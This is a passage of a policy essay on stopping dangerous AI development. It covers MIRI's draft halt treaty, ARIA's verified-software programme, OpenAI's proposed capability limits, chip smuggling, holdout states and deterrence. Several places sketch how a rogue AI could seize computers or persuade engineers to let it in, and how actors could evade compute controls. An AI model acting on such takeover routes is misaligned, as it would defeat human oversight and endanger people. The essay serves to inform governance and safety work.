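The programme then dropped the second phase of its tests on physical systems. It had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way of using AI than a general-purpose chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available", where "dual-use" means useful for both good and harmful purposes. If the public can use a dangerous model without going through a gatekeeper, the gatekeeper can't protect anyone from that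 model.

Davidad became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as director. In her May 2026 thesis, she judges that a timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and turns to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. By December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to work in eight-week cycles, building security software with machine-checked proofs while a separate team tried to break it.

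These changes are much more informative about timing and politics than about whether a guarantee can replace a tracing check. Davidad's plan needed rivals to wait for up to 15 years, and the people running the programme no longer expect an agreement on the gatekeeper soon enough, which counts heavily against the plan as a way to end the acute risk period. But ARIA gave up the second phase of its physical tests before anyone could find out whether a gatekeeper would work on a real grid, so the idea has not been shown to fail there. ARIA also cancelled the £18 million competition because AI was improving faster than expected, which slightly supports the hypothesis that machines will be able to find the proofs.

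The new aim is easier to reach. A decade ago, an American military programme built formally verified software for a helicopter that a crew could fly. The verified parts withstood sustained hacking attempts. The work was slow and expensive, but AI could make it much cheaper. Davidad's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, because their equipment now often communicates over the internet.

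If verified software became standard, a rogue AI would lose one of its best ways to seize computers and machinery. But attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting the hardware underneath. An AI that can't hack a power station might still persuade an engineer to let it in, and it could also design a disease. Better cybersecurity would lower the risk in each year of the acute risk period, but it wouldn't stop developers from building dangerous AI.

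## An international halt as a plan that people can read

Most of the plans so far either need a powerful AI or leave developers free to build a dangerous one. An international halt would forbid developers to build a dangerous AI, and governments could impose the halt without help from advanced AI. That makes it the most direct test of premise 5, that nothing people can do unaided is strong enough.

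*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out an international halt as a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary. Its four authors, all on MIRI's Technical Governance Team, presented a shorter version in 2026 at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They used language models to help with research and drafting, but people wrote the vast majority of the text.

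### What the draft treaty requires

The United States and China would lead by forming an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed, and a technical body would run the system from day to day. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the council may never have other members, but the two countries would press all other countries to join the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

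The central limit is on training compute. The treaty sorts new training runs by size, as the table shows. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that serves as the treaty's unit of computing power.)

| Size of training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing | A week to two years |
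| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than two years |

People could keep using models from before the treaty, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. These limits are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

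Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a declared facility, open to inspectors. They would still own the chips and could use them remotely for permitted work. Factories could keep making AI chips as long as the technical body tracked each one.

The treaty also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would still be allowed. The restrictions are necessary because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling threefold each year, according to Scher and colleagues. After four more years at that rate, developers would need 1/81 as much compute. Training a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years on 16 H100s, but matching it would then take only nine days on the same chips.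 To enforce the restrictions, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Enforcement may be feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff between them.

If one country suspected another of cheating, it could request a "challenge inspection". The suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so as the text stands, the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites. If one did, the other would have to rely on its intelligence services.

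Governments wouldn't have to accept all this at once. Scher and colleagues describe a possible path in six stages. The two heads of state first issue a joint declaration and start tracking chips, then open secure channels and exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems. In the third stage they negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, and in the fourth the treaty takes effect. The last two stages are for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then building it safely.

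The draft concedes that a halt would give up useful AI and the American lead, and would cost industry and investors money. Inspectors might leak secrets, and governments might abuse their new powers.

### How MIRI came to propose a halt

Yudkowsky argued in item 4 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that "we can't just 'decide not to build AGI'" because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving their algorithms and publishing them. The draft's rules on chips address the first reason, and its rules on research address the second.

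Yudkowsky had allowed for a halt if it stopped all progress in hardware and software. The draft nearly meets that condition. The biggest change is in MIRI's view of whether governments might agree to such a halt.

The institute explained the change in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Until recently, MIRI had much more hope of using a safely built AI to stop other developers than of a treaty, whose difficulties seemed obvious. Then it lost hope that anyone would learn to build such an AI in time, while politicians and the public took its warnings more seriously than it had expected. In March 2023, nine months after posting his list, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. If governments wouldn't go that far, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose a halt later.

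MIRI thought its policy work was very unlikely to save the world, but expected every other plan it knew of to do even worse. So MIRI doesn't treat premise 5 as certain, though it thinks the premise will probably hold in practice.

### Reading one clause

Article V contains the rule about 16 H100s. Suppose a legislator with no training in computing has to vote on it.

An assistant with a calculator could first check, in a few minutes, whether the number makes sense. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s, the largest set of chips allowed outside a declared facility, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Someone who secretly misused them could therefore pass the lower limit of 10²² FLOP quite easily, in about 630,000 seconds, or just over seven days. Passing the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a hundred times as long, or about two years.

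Next, the legislator might look for a loophole, such as a company keeping 15 chips in each of 1,000 offices and connecting them over the internet. This would be illegal because the treaty's definition of a cluster includes any chips "networked to perform workloads together", but inspectors might not notice it.

The legislator can also ask whom the rule would affect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individuals would have to give up their chips. Universities and small companies might, and the US government would have to pay compensation if it seized their property.

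Finally, the legislator could find a problem, without special knowledge, by comparing the clause with the rest of the document. Article V gives governments 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and move it to a declared facility. But according to an appendix, finding all the clusters of between 16 and 100 H100s would take about two years. As written, every country might be in breach of the treaty after four months. Scher and colleagues present their numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise, and the 120-day deadline needs revising.

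The legislator can't work out how people will react. Owners might declare their chips, or ship them abroad before the deadline. Engineers who lose access to large clusters might find other jobs, or might put all their effort into methods that need fewer chips. The treaty also requires each country to hand over a register of every large cluster's location. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips in a few places, because governments could disable them more easily, but a general might see the register as a list of targets and advise against signing.

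So people can only partly do a tracing check of the clause, as was true for most of the historical projects. But most of these failures would make the halt ineffective and leave the world about as exposed to AI as it is now. The main exception is the article on enforcement, which permits military strikes as a last resort and could start a war.

Governments could also correct many of their mistakes. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten a compute limit immediately, but the council would have to approve the change within 30 days. The council would also hold a conference every three years to review the whole treaty. The Montreal Protocol became strong enough through a similar process.

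### Objections to the draft

The most obvious objection to a halt is the lack of political will. Scher and colleagues accept this, writing that as of mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to one. They believe leaders would act if they understood the risk, because even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade them. This may be too hopeful, since several heads of AI companies have publicly given estimates around that level or called superintelligence a threat to humanity's existence, and their companies have kept building it.

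A halt could last decades, and the longer it lasts, the more benefits are lost. By Carlsmith's test, each year of delay must lower the risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. If the risk is 10% and a halt would remove all of it, the halt is worthwhile for at least ten years and perhaps for a hundred. If it would remove only half the risk, it is worthwhile for at least five years and perhaps for fifty. Scher and colleagues reply that the treaty would keep today's AI available and make exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars.

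Some critics think the risk is far too speculative to justify the sacrifices a halt would require. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) disputes the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would cause human extinction. The draft's introduction starts from that book.

A government that tracks researchers and controls all the large computers could also use those powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might give unrivalled power to between one and ten people. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and international oversight as safeguards. Their comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is fifty years away, people would live under surveillance for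 decades to prevent a concentration of power that was still far off.

Another problem has grown since they wrote the draft. The treaty mainly limits training and lets people keep running existing models. In August 2025 it wasn't obvious that those models could do much to advance research towards superintelligence. Since then, AI has helped to settle famous problems in mathematics, and the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If existing models can do the research that the treaty restricts, inspectors will also have to monitor how people use them. Scher and colleagues warned that this would be more invasive, and might become impossible if governments waited too long. If it did become impossible, the treaty would require owners to switch off their chips, which would be safer but far more expensive.

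This affects premise 5 directly. According to the paper, the treaty would be strong enough if governments adopted it in 2025, and it gets weaker with every year they delay.

### What has to happen during the halt

A halt would end the acute risk period only for as long as it held, so even a successful one might only postpone the catastrophe. If the treaty had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, the chance of it collapsing within thirty years would be about 45%. Chips would probably still exist after a collapse, and people would still know how to train AI. A permanent solution has to come from what people do during the halt.

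Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Alignment researchers have a record, built up over years, of solving the problems they set out to solve.
- Experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence.
- Strong controls keep dangerous AI away from people who would misuse it.
- A single project, which the whole world can monitor, builds the superintelligence cautiously.

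Nobody knows how long a halt would need to last. Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told a US Senate forum that solving alignment might plausibly take generations. A reader of MIRI's strategy update was more hopeful, pointing out that a field can seem stuck for decades until somebody finds the right concepts, as Einstein did with special relativity. Scher and colleagues say that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that allows for a long pause in case five years isn't enough.

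Some companies hope to use AI to automate alignment research, which might speed it up enough for a short pause to be sufficient. The draft calls this a gamble because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be too dangerous to use.

The second condition brings back the difficulty of checking, because somebody will have to judge whether a method that works on weak systems will also work on a superintelligence that nobody has built. The treaty's limits make this harder, since researchers couldn't normally train large models to test their ideas, although the technical body could allow exceptions for safety evaluations. But researchers would have decades to correct their mistakes, far longer than Yudkowsky expects the first developers of AGI to have.

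The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* acknowledges that regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to lift a halt. This is one reason Soares favours creating smarter humans first and leaving alignment to them. He thinks the risks are far lower and that success would be much easier to recognise.

### Governments in late 2026

In September 2026 the American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and they set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

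Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. But *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president has praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Either way, the accord is about how companies supervise themselves, so they could keep every promise in it and still train much larger models next year.

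In September 2026 the US government announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Trump and President Xi Jinping then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, but didn't say what these would be. These talks are roughly where the draft's first two stages begin. MIRI has compiled Chinese statements going back to 2017 as evidence that China is willing to engage on AI governance, but letting American inspectors approve Chinese training runs would be a much larger commitment.

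Several proposals in the US Congress would go further than the accord, though none is law. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast AI's abilities grow. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the closest to MIRI's draft. It would outlaw superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. But no American law can stop a company in China, so Scher and colleagues estimate that a ban in the United States alone might gain the world only about six months.

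### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

The companies have also begun to discuss limits among themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants rival developers to agree on "a stopping point", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). They would promise not to cross a first limit until they could better understand and monitor what AI systems do. Then they would set the next limit.

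He would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text. OpenAI measures it on its own unpublished code and reports the logarithm, with lower scores being better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means, if the logarithm is natural, that it typically gave the correct fragment a probability of about 37%. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects further major changes at around 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be.

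His colleagues Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed with a more general proposal on 30 November. They want to limit how much smarter than people an AI may be, and to relax the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they argue even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". So people who are building these systems have a worry close to Yudkowsky's about plans that nobody can check.

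Perplexity has a technical flaw as a shared limit. As Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic's models divide text into more fragments than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give the next word a 25% chance. A model that treats the word as a single fragment scores 1.39, while one that splits it in two averages 0.69 per fragment. The second model would seem much closer to the limit although it is no better at predicting the word.

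Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's scores on 4 December and gave a further reason for caution. According to The Rupture Brief, he cited two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which both score about 0.904. On Anthropic's own index of ability, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. The difference comes from later training that rewards a model for good answers. Kaplan argues that if companies limited only the earlier stage, they would do more of this later training, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic prefers to compare several measures at once, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026).

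The draft treaty largely avoids this problem because it counts the compute used in both stages. It would also have inspectors from a rival country approve the larger runs. OpenAI's two essays don't name any outside verifier, though Kaplan's reply discusses evaluators who work inside the companies.

OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this hurt its competitive position. So a leading company will sometimes pause without a treaty. But Pachocki warns that any company that slows down alone risks handing control of the technology to one that doesn't.

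## What it takes to stop developers who refuse to join

A single developer that refuses to stop could cause a halt to fail, even if nearly all the others comply. A *holdout* is a state, company or group that keeps developing dangerous AI after others have agreed to stop. Premise 5, that nothing people can do unaided is strong enough, therefore depends largely on whether states could use their current abilities to stop a holdout. They would have to detect it, deny it chips and expertise, and force it to stop if it continued anyway.

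### Detecting a holdout

Large data centres are hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes leading systems that have more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Outsiders can learn a lot about such a site without anyone's permission. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses commercial satellite images to study a site in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Its three-storey buildings look nearly identical, but those in one zone have so few cooling towers that they probably don't contain powerful AI chips. The cooling equipment on four other buildings suggests that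 they could run 286 megawatts of computers. Water vapour above a tower and the blur of moving fans suggested that most of the four were in use. Cottier and Bye combined this evidence with estimates of Huawei's chip sales and concluded that the working chips were equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The estimate is rough, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better. But overhead images can't show whether the chips inside a building are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors or monitoring devices on the chips might be able to tell, but a holdout wouldn't accept either.

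In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI (2026) describes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. States may refuse to let rivals inspect sensitive military sites, so even an honest state might be unable to prove that it has no hidden chips. A state that expects a ban might also stockpile chips. But so few researchers can advance the most capable AI that a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret project without being noticed.

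Small sites are much harder to find. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty allows outside declared facilities draw roughly 20 kilowatts, about as much as three home car chargers, and no satellite would detect them. To find a holdout of that size, a state would need an informer or a record of who bought the chips.

### Denying it chips

A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and a few suppliers provide the memory and machines those factories need. Barnett therefore expects tracking new chips to be much easier than finding those already sold. If the United States and China both joined a halt, a holdout elsewhere would have almost nowhere to buy chips.

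American export controls are a test of a harder case, because they target the rival best able to make its own chips. The United States has been trying to deny advanced chips to China since October 2022, and the controls have held China back. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips rely on. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

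However, a country can be far behind and still have enough chips to be dangerous. At the speed assumed earlier for the treaty's limits, the chips at Horinger could perform 10²⁶ operations, more than thirty times what DeepSeek used to train V3, in about two weeks.

Smugglers have also weakened the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations alone cover nearly 300,000. About half of these come from one American case, in which prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Trade statistics are also consistent with smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion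 of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

Investigations can take a long time. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, in June 2025. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that US authorities confirmed their investigation in November 2026. The allegations are unproven, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the company's missing chips reached China.

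Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators detect about a quarter of the chips that smugglers divert. Epoch AI also says that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments. Detecting those shipments helps investigators count the chips but doesn't recover them. If 1% of the estimated total, or 6,600 chips, were at one hidden site, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six months.

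These figures probably exaggerate how many chips would leak during a joint halt. Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal in China, and journalists have found dozens of dealers offering them. If the Chinese government had agreed to a halt, it would have reason to close that market. So the evidence on smuggling mostly shows how hard it is to deny chips to a country whose government welcomes them.

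### Rented chips and borrowed expertise

A developer can also rent chips abroad instead of importing them. A US rule has restricted this since 19 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says it issued the rule to stop people from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

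Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s, which would need about four years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Data centres linked to work as one count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's chips among them. Operators who already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

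The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions. The new limit on renting doesn't cover a company headquartered in Switzerland, for example, so a halt would need a similar limit for everybody. Rented chips are easier to take away than smuggled ones, because the owner of the data centre can cut the customer off.

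Holdouts also need expertise, and they can get some of it by *distillation*, training a model on answers from a more capable one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that this could undercut the chip controls by letting Chinese developers draw on the abilities of their American rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded with safeguards. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), these safeguards are one reason the Chinese company Z.AI is late with its next large model. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power.

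So denial can delay a capable company by months, or perhaps a year per model, but it hasn't made either of these companies give up. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a smaller model with a new design, which it says performs as well as models about three or four times as large.

### The falling need for compute

The best reason to think that ordinary means will fail is that the compute needed for a given ability is steadily falling, as Z.AI's new design illustrates. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues use, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, less than half of the draft treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴.

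Nobody knows the rate precisely. The most widely used estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives as 2.83-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold a year. The table shows what each rate would mean for a system that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Yearly fall | Operations needed after five years | Time on 16 H100s | Years until the system needs only 10²⁴ |
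|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 6 years | 6.6 |
| 2.83-fold | 5.5 × 10²³ | 13 months | 4.4 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 × 10²² | 9 days | 2.6 |

Barnett cites estimates as high as sixtyfold a year. After five years at that rate, 16 chips could train the system in about eight seconds, so extrapolating that far would be unwise. Other measures of progress also give scattered results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained with similar amounts of compute and found yearly gains in ability ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its scale, with a median of about 0.4.

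Chips are getting cheaper too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Combined with a threefold yearly fall in the compute required, this would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $110,000 in five years.

The danger may start well above 10²⁶ operations, since developers have already trained models of about that size without a catastrophe. If it starts at 10²⁸, states have more time, but not much, because the requirement would fall to 10²⁴ in about nine years at the 2.83-fold rate.

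A halt might slow algorithmic progress, however. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from just two innovations that help more as models get larger. These were replacing an older type of neural network with the transformer and finding a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If that is right, progress seemed steady partly because developers kept using more compute. A holdout with a few chips would gain less from such innovations than a large company, and a freeze on the size of training runs would slow progress even without a ban on research. But this conclusion rests partly on extrapolation, and AI that can automate research might speed progress up again.

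### Five more developers in two years

Yudkowsky claims in *AGI Ruin* that within two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, five more could do so too. This looks plausible if nobody intervenes. Suppose Colossus 2 could train such an AI today. Horinger has about a fourteenth as much capacity. If the capacity required falls threefold a year, Horinger could train an equally dangerous AI in the same time about two years and five months from now, or in a year and a half if it falls sixfold a year. Some developers wouldn't have to wait. According to Epoch AI, sites belonging to Google, SpaceX, Anthropic and Amazon, Microsoft, and Meta have each held the record for size at some point since August 2024.

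But most of these developers are American companies, which a single law could stop. Yudkowsky counts the developers a halt must cover, and only those that refused to obey it would be holdouts. His prediction that weaker and weaker developers will follow is more troubling, because a halt would then have to cover more of them each year.

### Released models and scattered training

A developer that refuses to join may not have to train a model from scratch. If a company has released a capable model openly, anyone can download it, run it and train it further. The files for the best open models come to about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running one takes only a few. He considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

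Export controls can't undo a model's release. Governments could try to monitor every small group of chips that could run the model, but preventing the release would work much better. A halt would therefore be much easier to enforce if it started before anyone had published such a model than if it started a week afterwards.

Developers can also spread training over many sites. A company with 15 chips in each of 1,000 offices could perform 10²⁶ operations in about eleven weeks if the connections between offices didn't slow the chips down. In practice the connections would slow them down, though researchers are working on training methods that need less communication. Barnett suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored group of chips may have, lowering the number of chips allowed, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. He admits that a competent adversary might evade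 the internet providers. Intelligence agencies could search for such operations directly if they knew what to look for.

### Compelling a holdout to stop

Governments can already compel a company on their own territory by revoking its licence, seizing its chips and arresting its managers. If the company moves abroad, they need help from its new host country, which they may get by offering trade or threatening penalties. Most countries depend too heavily on trade to ignore the United States and China acting together.

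Compelling a state that resists such pressure is much harder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) gives three examples of states sabotaging one another's weapons programmes: American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. The record isn't encouraging, since North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

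The threat of sabotage might achieve more than sabotage itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country sees that a rival is about to train an AI that could dominate the world or escape control, it can disrupt the project, for instance with a cyberattack. The rival knows this in advance, so it has little reason to spend billions on a project it expects to lose. If every major power can do the same to the others, they may all hold back without signing an agreement.

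The three insist that they aren't advocating attacks. They contrast MAIM with Yudkowsky's kind of pivotal act because MAIM relies on abilities and incentives that states already have. If they are right, ordinary states can restrain even a nuclear-armed holdout, and premise 5 is false as long as the deterrence lasts.

### What deterrence needs

Barnett and Scher doubt that it would last. Their research agenda discusses what would have to be true for deterrence of this kind to work:

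- Each side knows which activities will provoke a response, and the other side can observe them. One possible red line is training a model that reaches a certain level of skill at hacking.
- Each side can see enough of the other's projects to know when it has crossed the line.
- Each side is able to sabotage the other's projects, and can do so repeatedly.
- Leaders are willing to carry out the threat, and their rivals believe it.
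- The expected damage is large enough to outweigh the benefits of going ahead, and the rival weighs these as expected.
- The *breakout time*, which a country needs to go secretly from permitted AI to dangerous AI, is longer than its rivals need to notice and respond.
- Responses escalate in small steps, with clear ways to back down.

Several of these requirements conflict or become harder to meet over time. Companies need enough security to keep terrorists from stealing their models, but not so much that a rival state can't observe their work or interfere with it. The victim also learns from each act of sabotage what to defend, so the attackers may eventually run out of methods. Past sabotage mostly happened in wartime, so destroying a rival state's data centre in peacetime would be a drastic step.

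Breakout time is the weakest point because it shrinks as compute requirements fall. A secret site with 10,000 H100s needs about 116 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. If the compute needed to train an equivalent system falls by a factor of three each year, the same site will need only 13 days two years from now. An intelligence agency might notice the site, persuade its government and disrupt the project within four months, but it could hardly do so within two weeks. There could be even less warning if the last step to a dangerous AI were a small amount of extra training on an existing model.

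MAIM also works best against the danger countries fear most from each other, losing a contest for power. Barnett and Scher point out that even if the United States and China stopped fearing each other, they might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it. They rate the risk of war under MAIM as high and the risk of losing control as medium. They rate both risks as low under an international halt.

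They do think countries could make deterrence more stable by letting each other monitor AI projects and by dismantling data centres to lengthen the breakout time. But countries that did both would have something close to a halt. So deterrence is more promising as a way to enforce an agreement than as a substitute for one.

### Small groups, companies and nuclear-armed states

A small group is the easiest holdout to stop today. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000, so the 10,000 that could perform 10²⁶ operations in four months would cost over $300 million. Few groups could raise that much money, and fewer could spend it without anyone noticing. The police could stop such a group once they found it. But as the compute requirement falls, finding these groups will become the hard part, and deterrence won't help against people who don't expect retaliation or don't care about it.

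Companies are easier to find because they have staff, customers and large buildings. The evidence from Moonshot and Z.AI shows that a foreign government can slow a large company without having authority over it. Stopping one completely requires the cooperation of the government where it operates, and if that government refuses, it becomes the real holdout.

The claim that stopping a holdout would take superhuman abilities is most plausible for a nuclear-armed state determined to keep developing AI. Other countries can slow it by denying it chips, but it may already have enough. They can threaten sabotage, but it can threaten retaliation, and an invasion could start a nuclear war. No state now has a reliable way to force such a holdout to stop quickly without risking a disaster on that scale.

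But this applies to very few states. Of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, only the United States and China have companies close to the front of AI development. If both joined a halt and controlled the supply of chips, Russia or North Korea would have to rely mainly on the chips they already had. The hardest case is a refusal by the United States or China, because the draft treaty can't start until both agree. Each is open to persuasion and has its own reasons to fear an AI that nobody can control.

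Using a superhuman AI to stop these developers may not be safer either. An AI that could disable a nuclear power's projects against that country's will could probably disable its defences too. Christiano argues that the country would see this threat, and it might attack before the AI was ready.

Small groups may eventually become the better example for Yudkowsky's argument. If a dangerous AI ever needs only 16 chips, states would have to watch every small computer room in the world, which they can't do now. People could design such surveillance without superhuman insight, but running it might take more labour than they could supply and more intrusion than they would accept. States can still avoid this by restricting the research that lowers the number of chips needed, and the sooner they start, the fewer chips they will have to find.

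## Using AI to design the means of verifying an AI agreement

Even if the United States and China both wanted a halt, each would need to know that the other was keeping to it. The draft treaty would let inspectors from one country into the other's data centres, where they might learn valuable secrets. Both governments would find an agreement easier to accept if a device could confirm what a chip had done and reveal nothing else. Nobody has shown that such a device would be secure against a determined state, but an AI might help to design one. People would still write the treaty, and engineers could test the device before anyone relied on it.

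### What inspectors have to find out

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides compliance verification into four tasks: confirming that a country's declared computing work happened as described, that this work followed the rules, that known data centres did no other work, and that there are no hidden data centres. Finding hidden sites is mostly a job for intelligence agencies, but the other three tasks depend on knowing what particular chips did.

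Inspectors can check where the chips are by counting them and installing cameras. A chip could also prove its rough location remotely by answering messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The chip has to sign each answer with a secret key, or another computer could answer for it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the main security problem is protecting this key, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location.

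Establishing what the chips run is harder. A company might claim to be answering customers' questions while it trains a model, or declare ten unrelated training runs that are really stages of one large run. One approach is to account for the chips' time. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁴ operations, the treaty's upper limit, takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or just under 4% of the total. To rule out a forbidden run that month, inspectors have to account for more than 96% of the chips' time.

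Inspectors from one country could quite easily check whether another was complying if they were allowed to read all its code and data. But they would then learn how the other country builds its AI, which could help their own country catch up and make the race worse. They might also steal the models. A trusted third party could look at everything and report only whether each country had complied, but finding one that all the major powers would accept would be extremely hard.

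### A second processor in a sealed box

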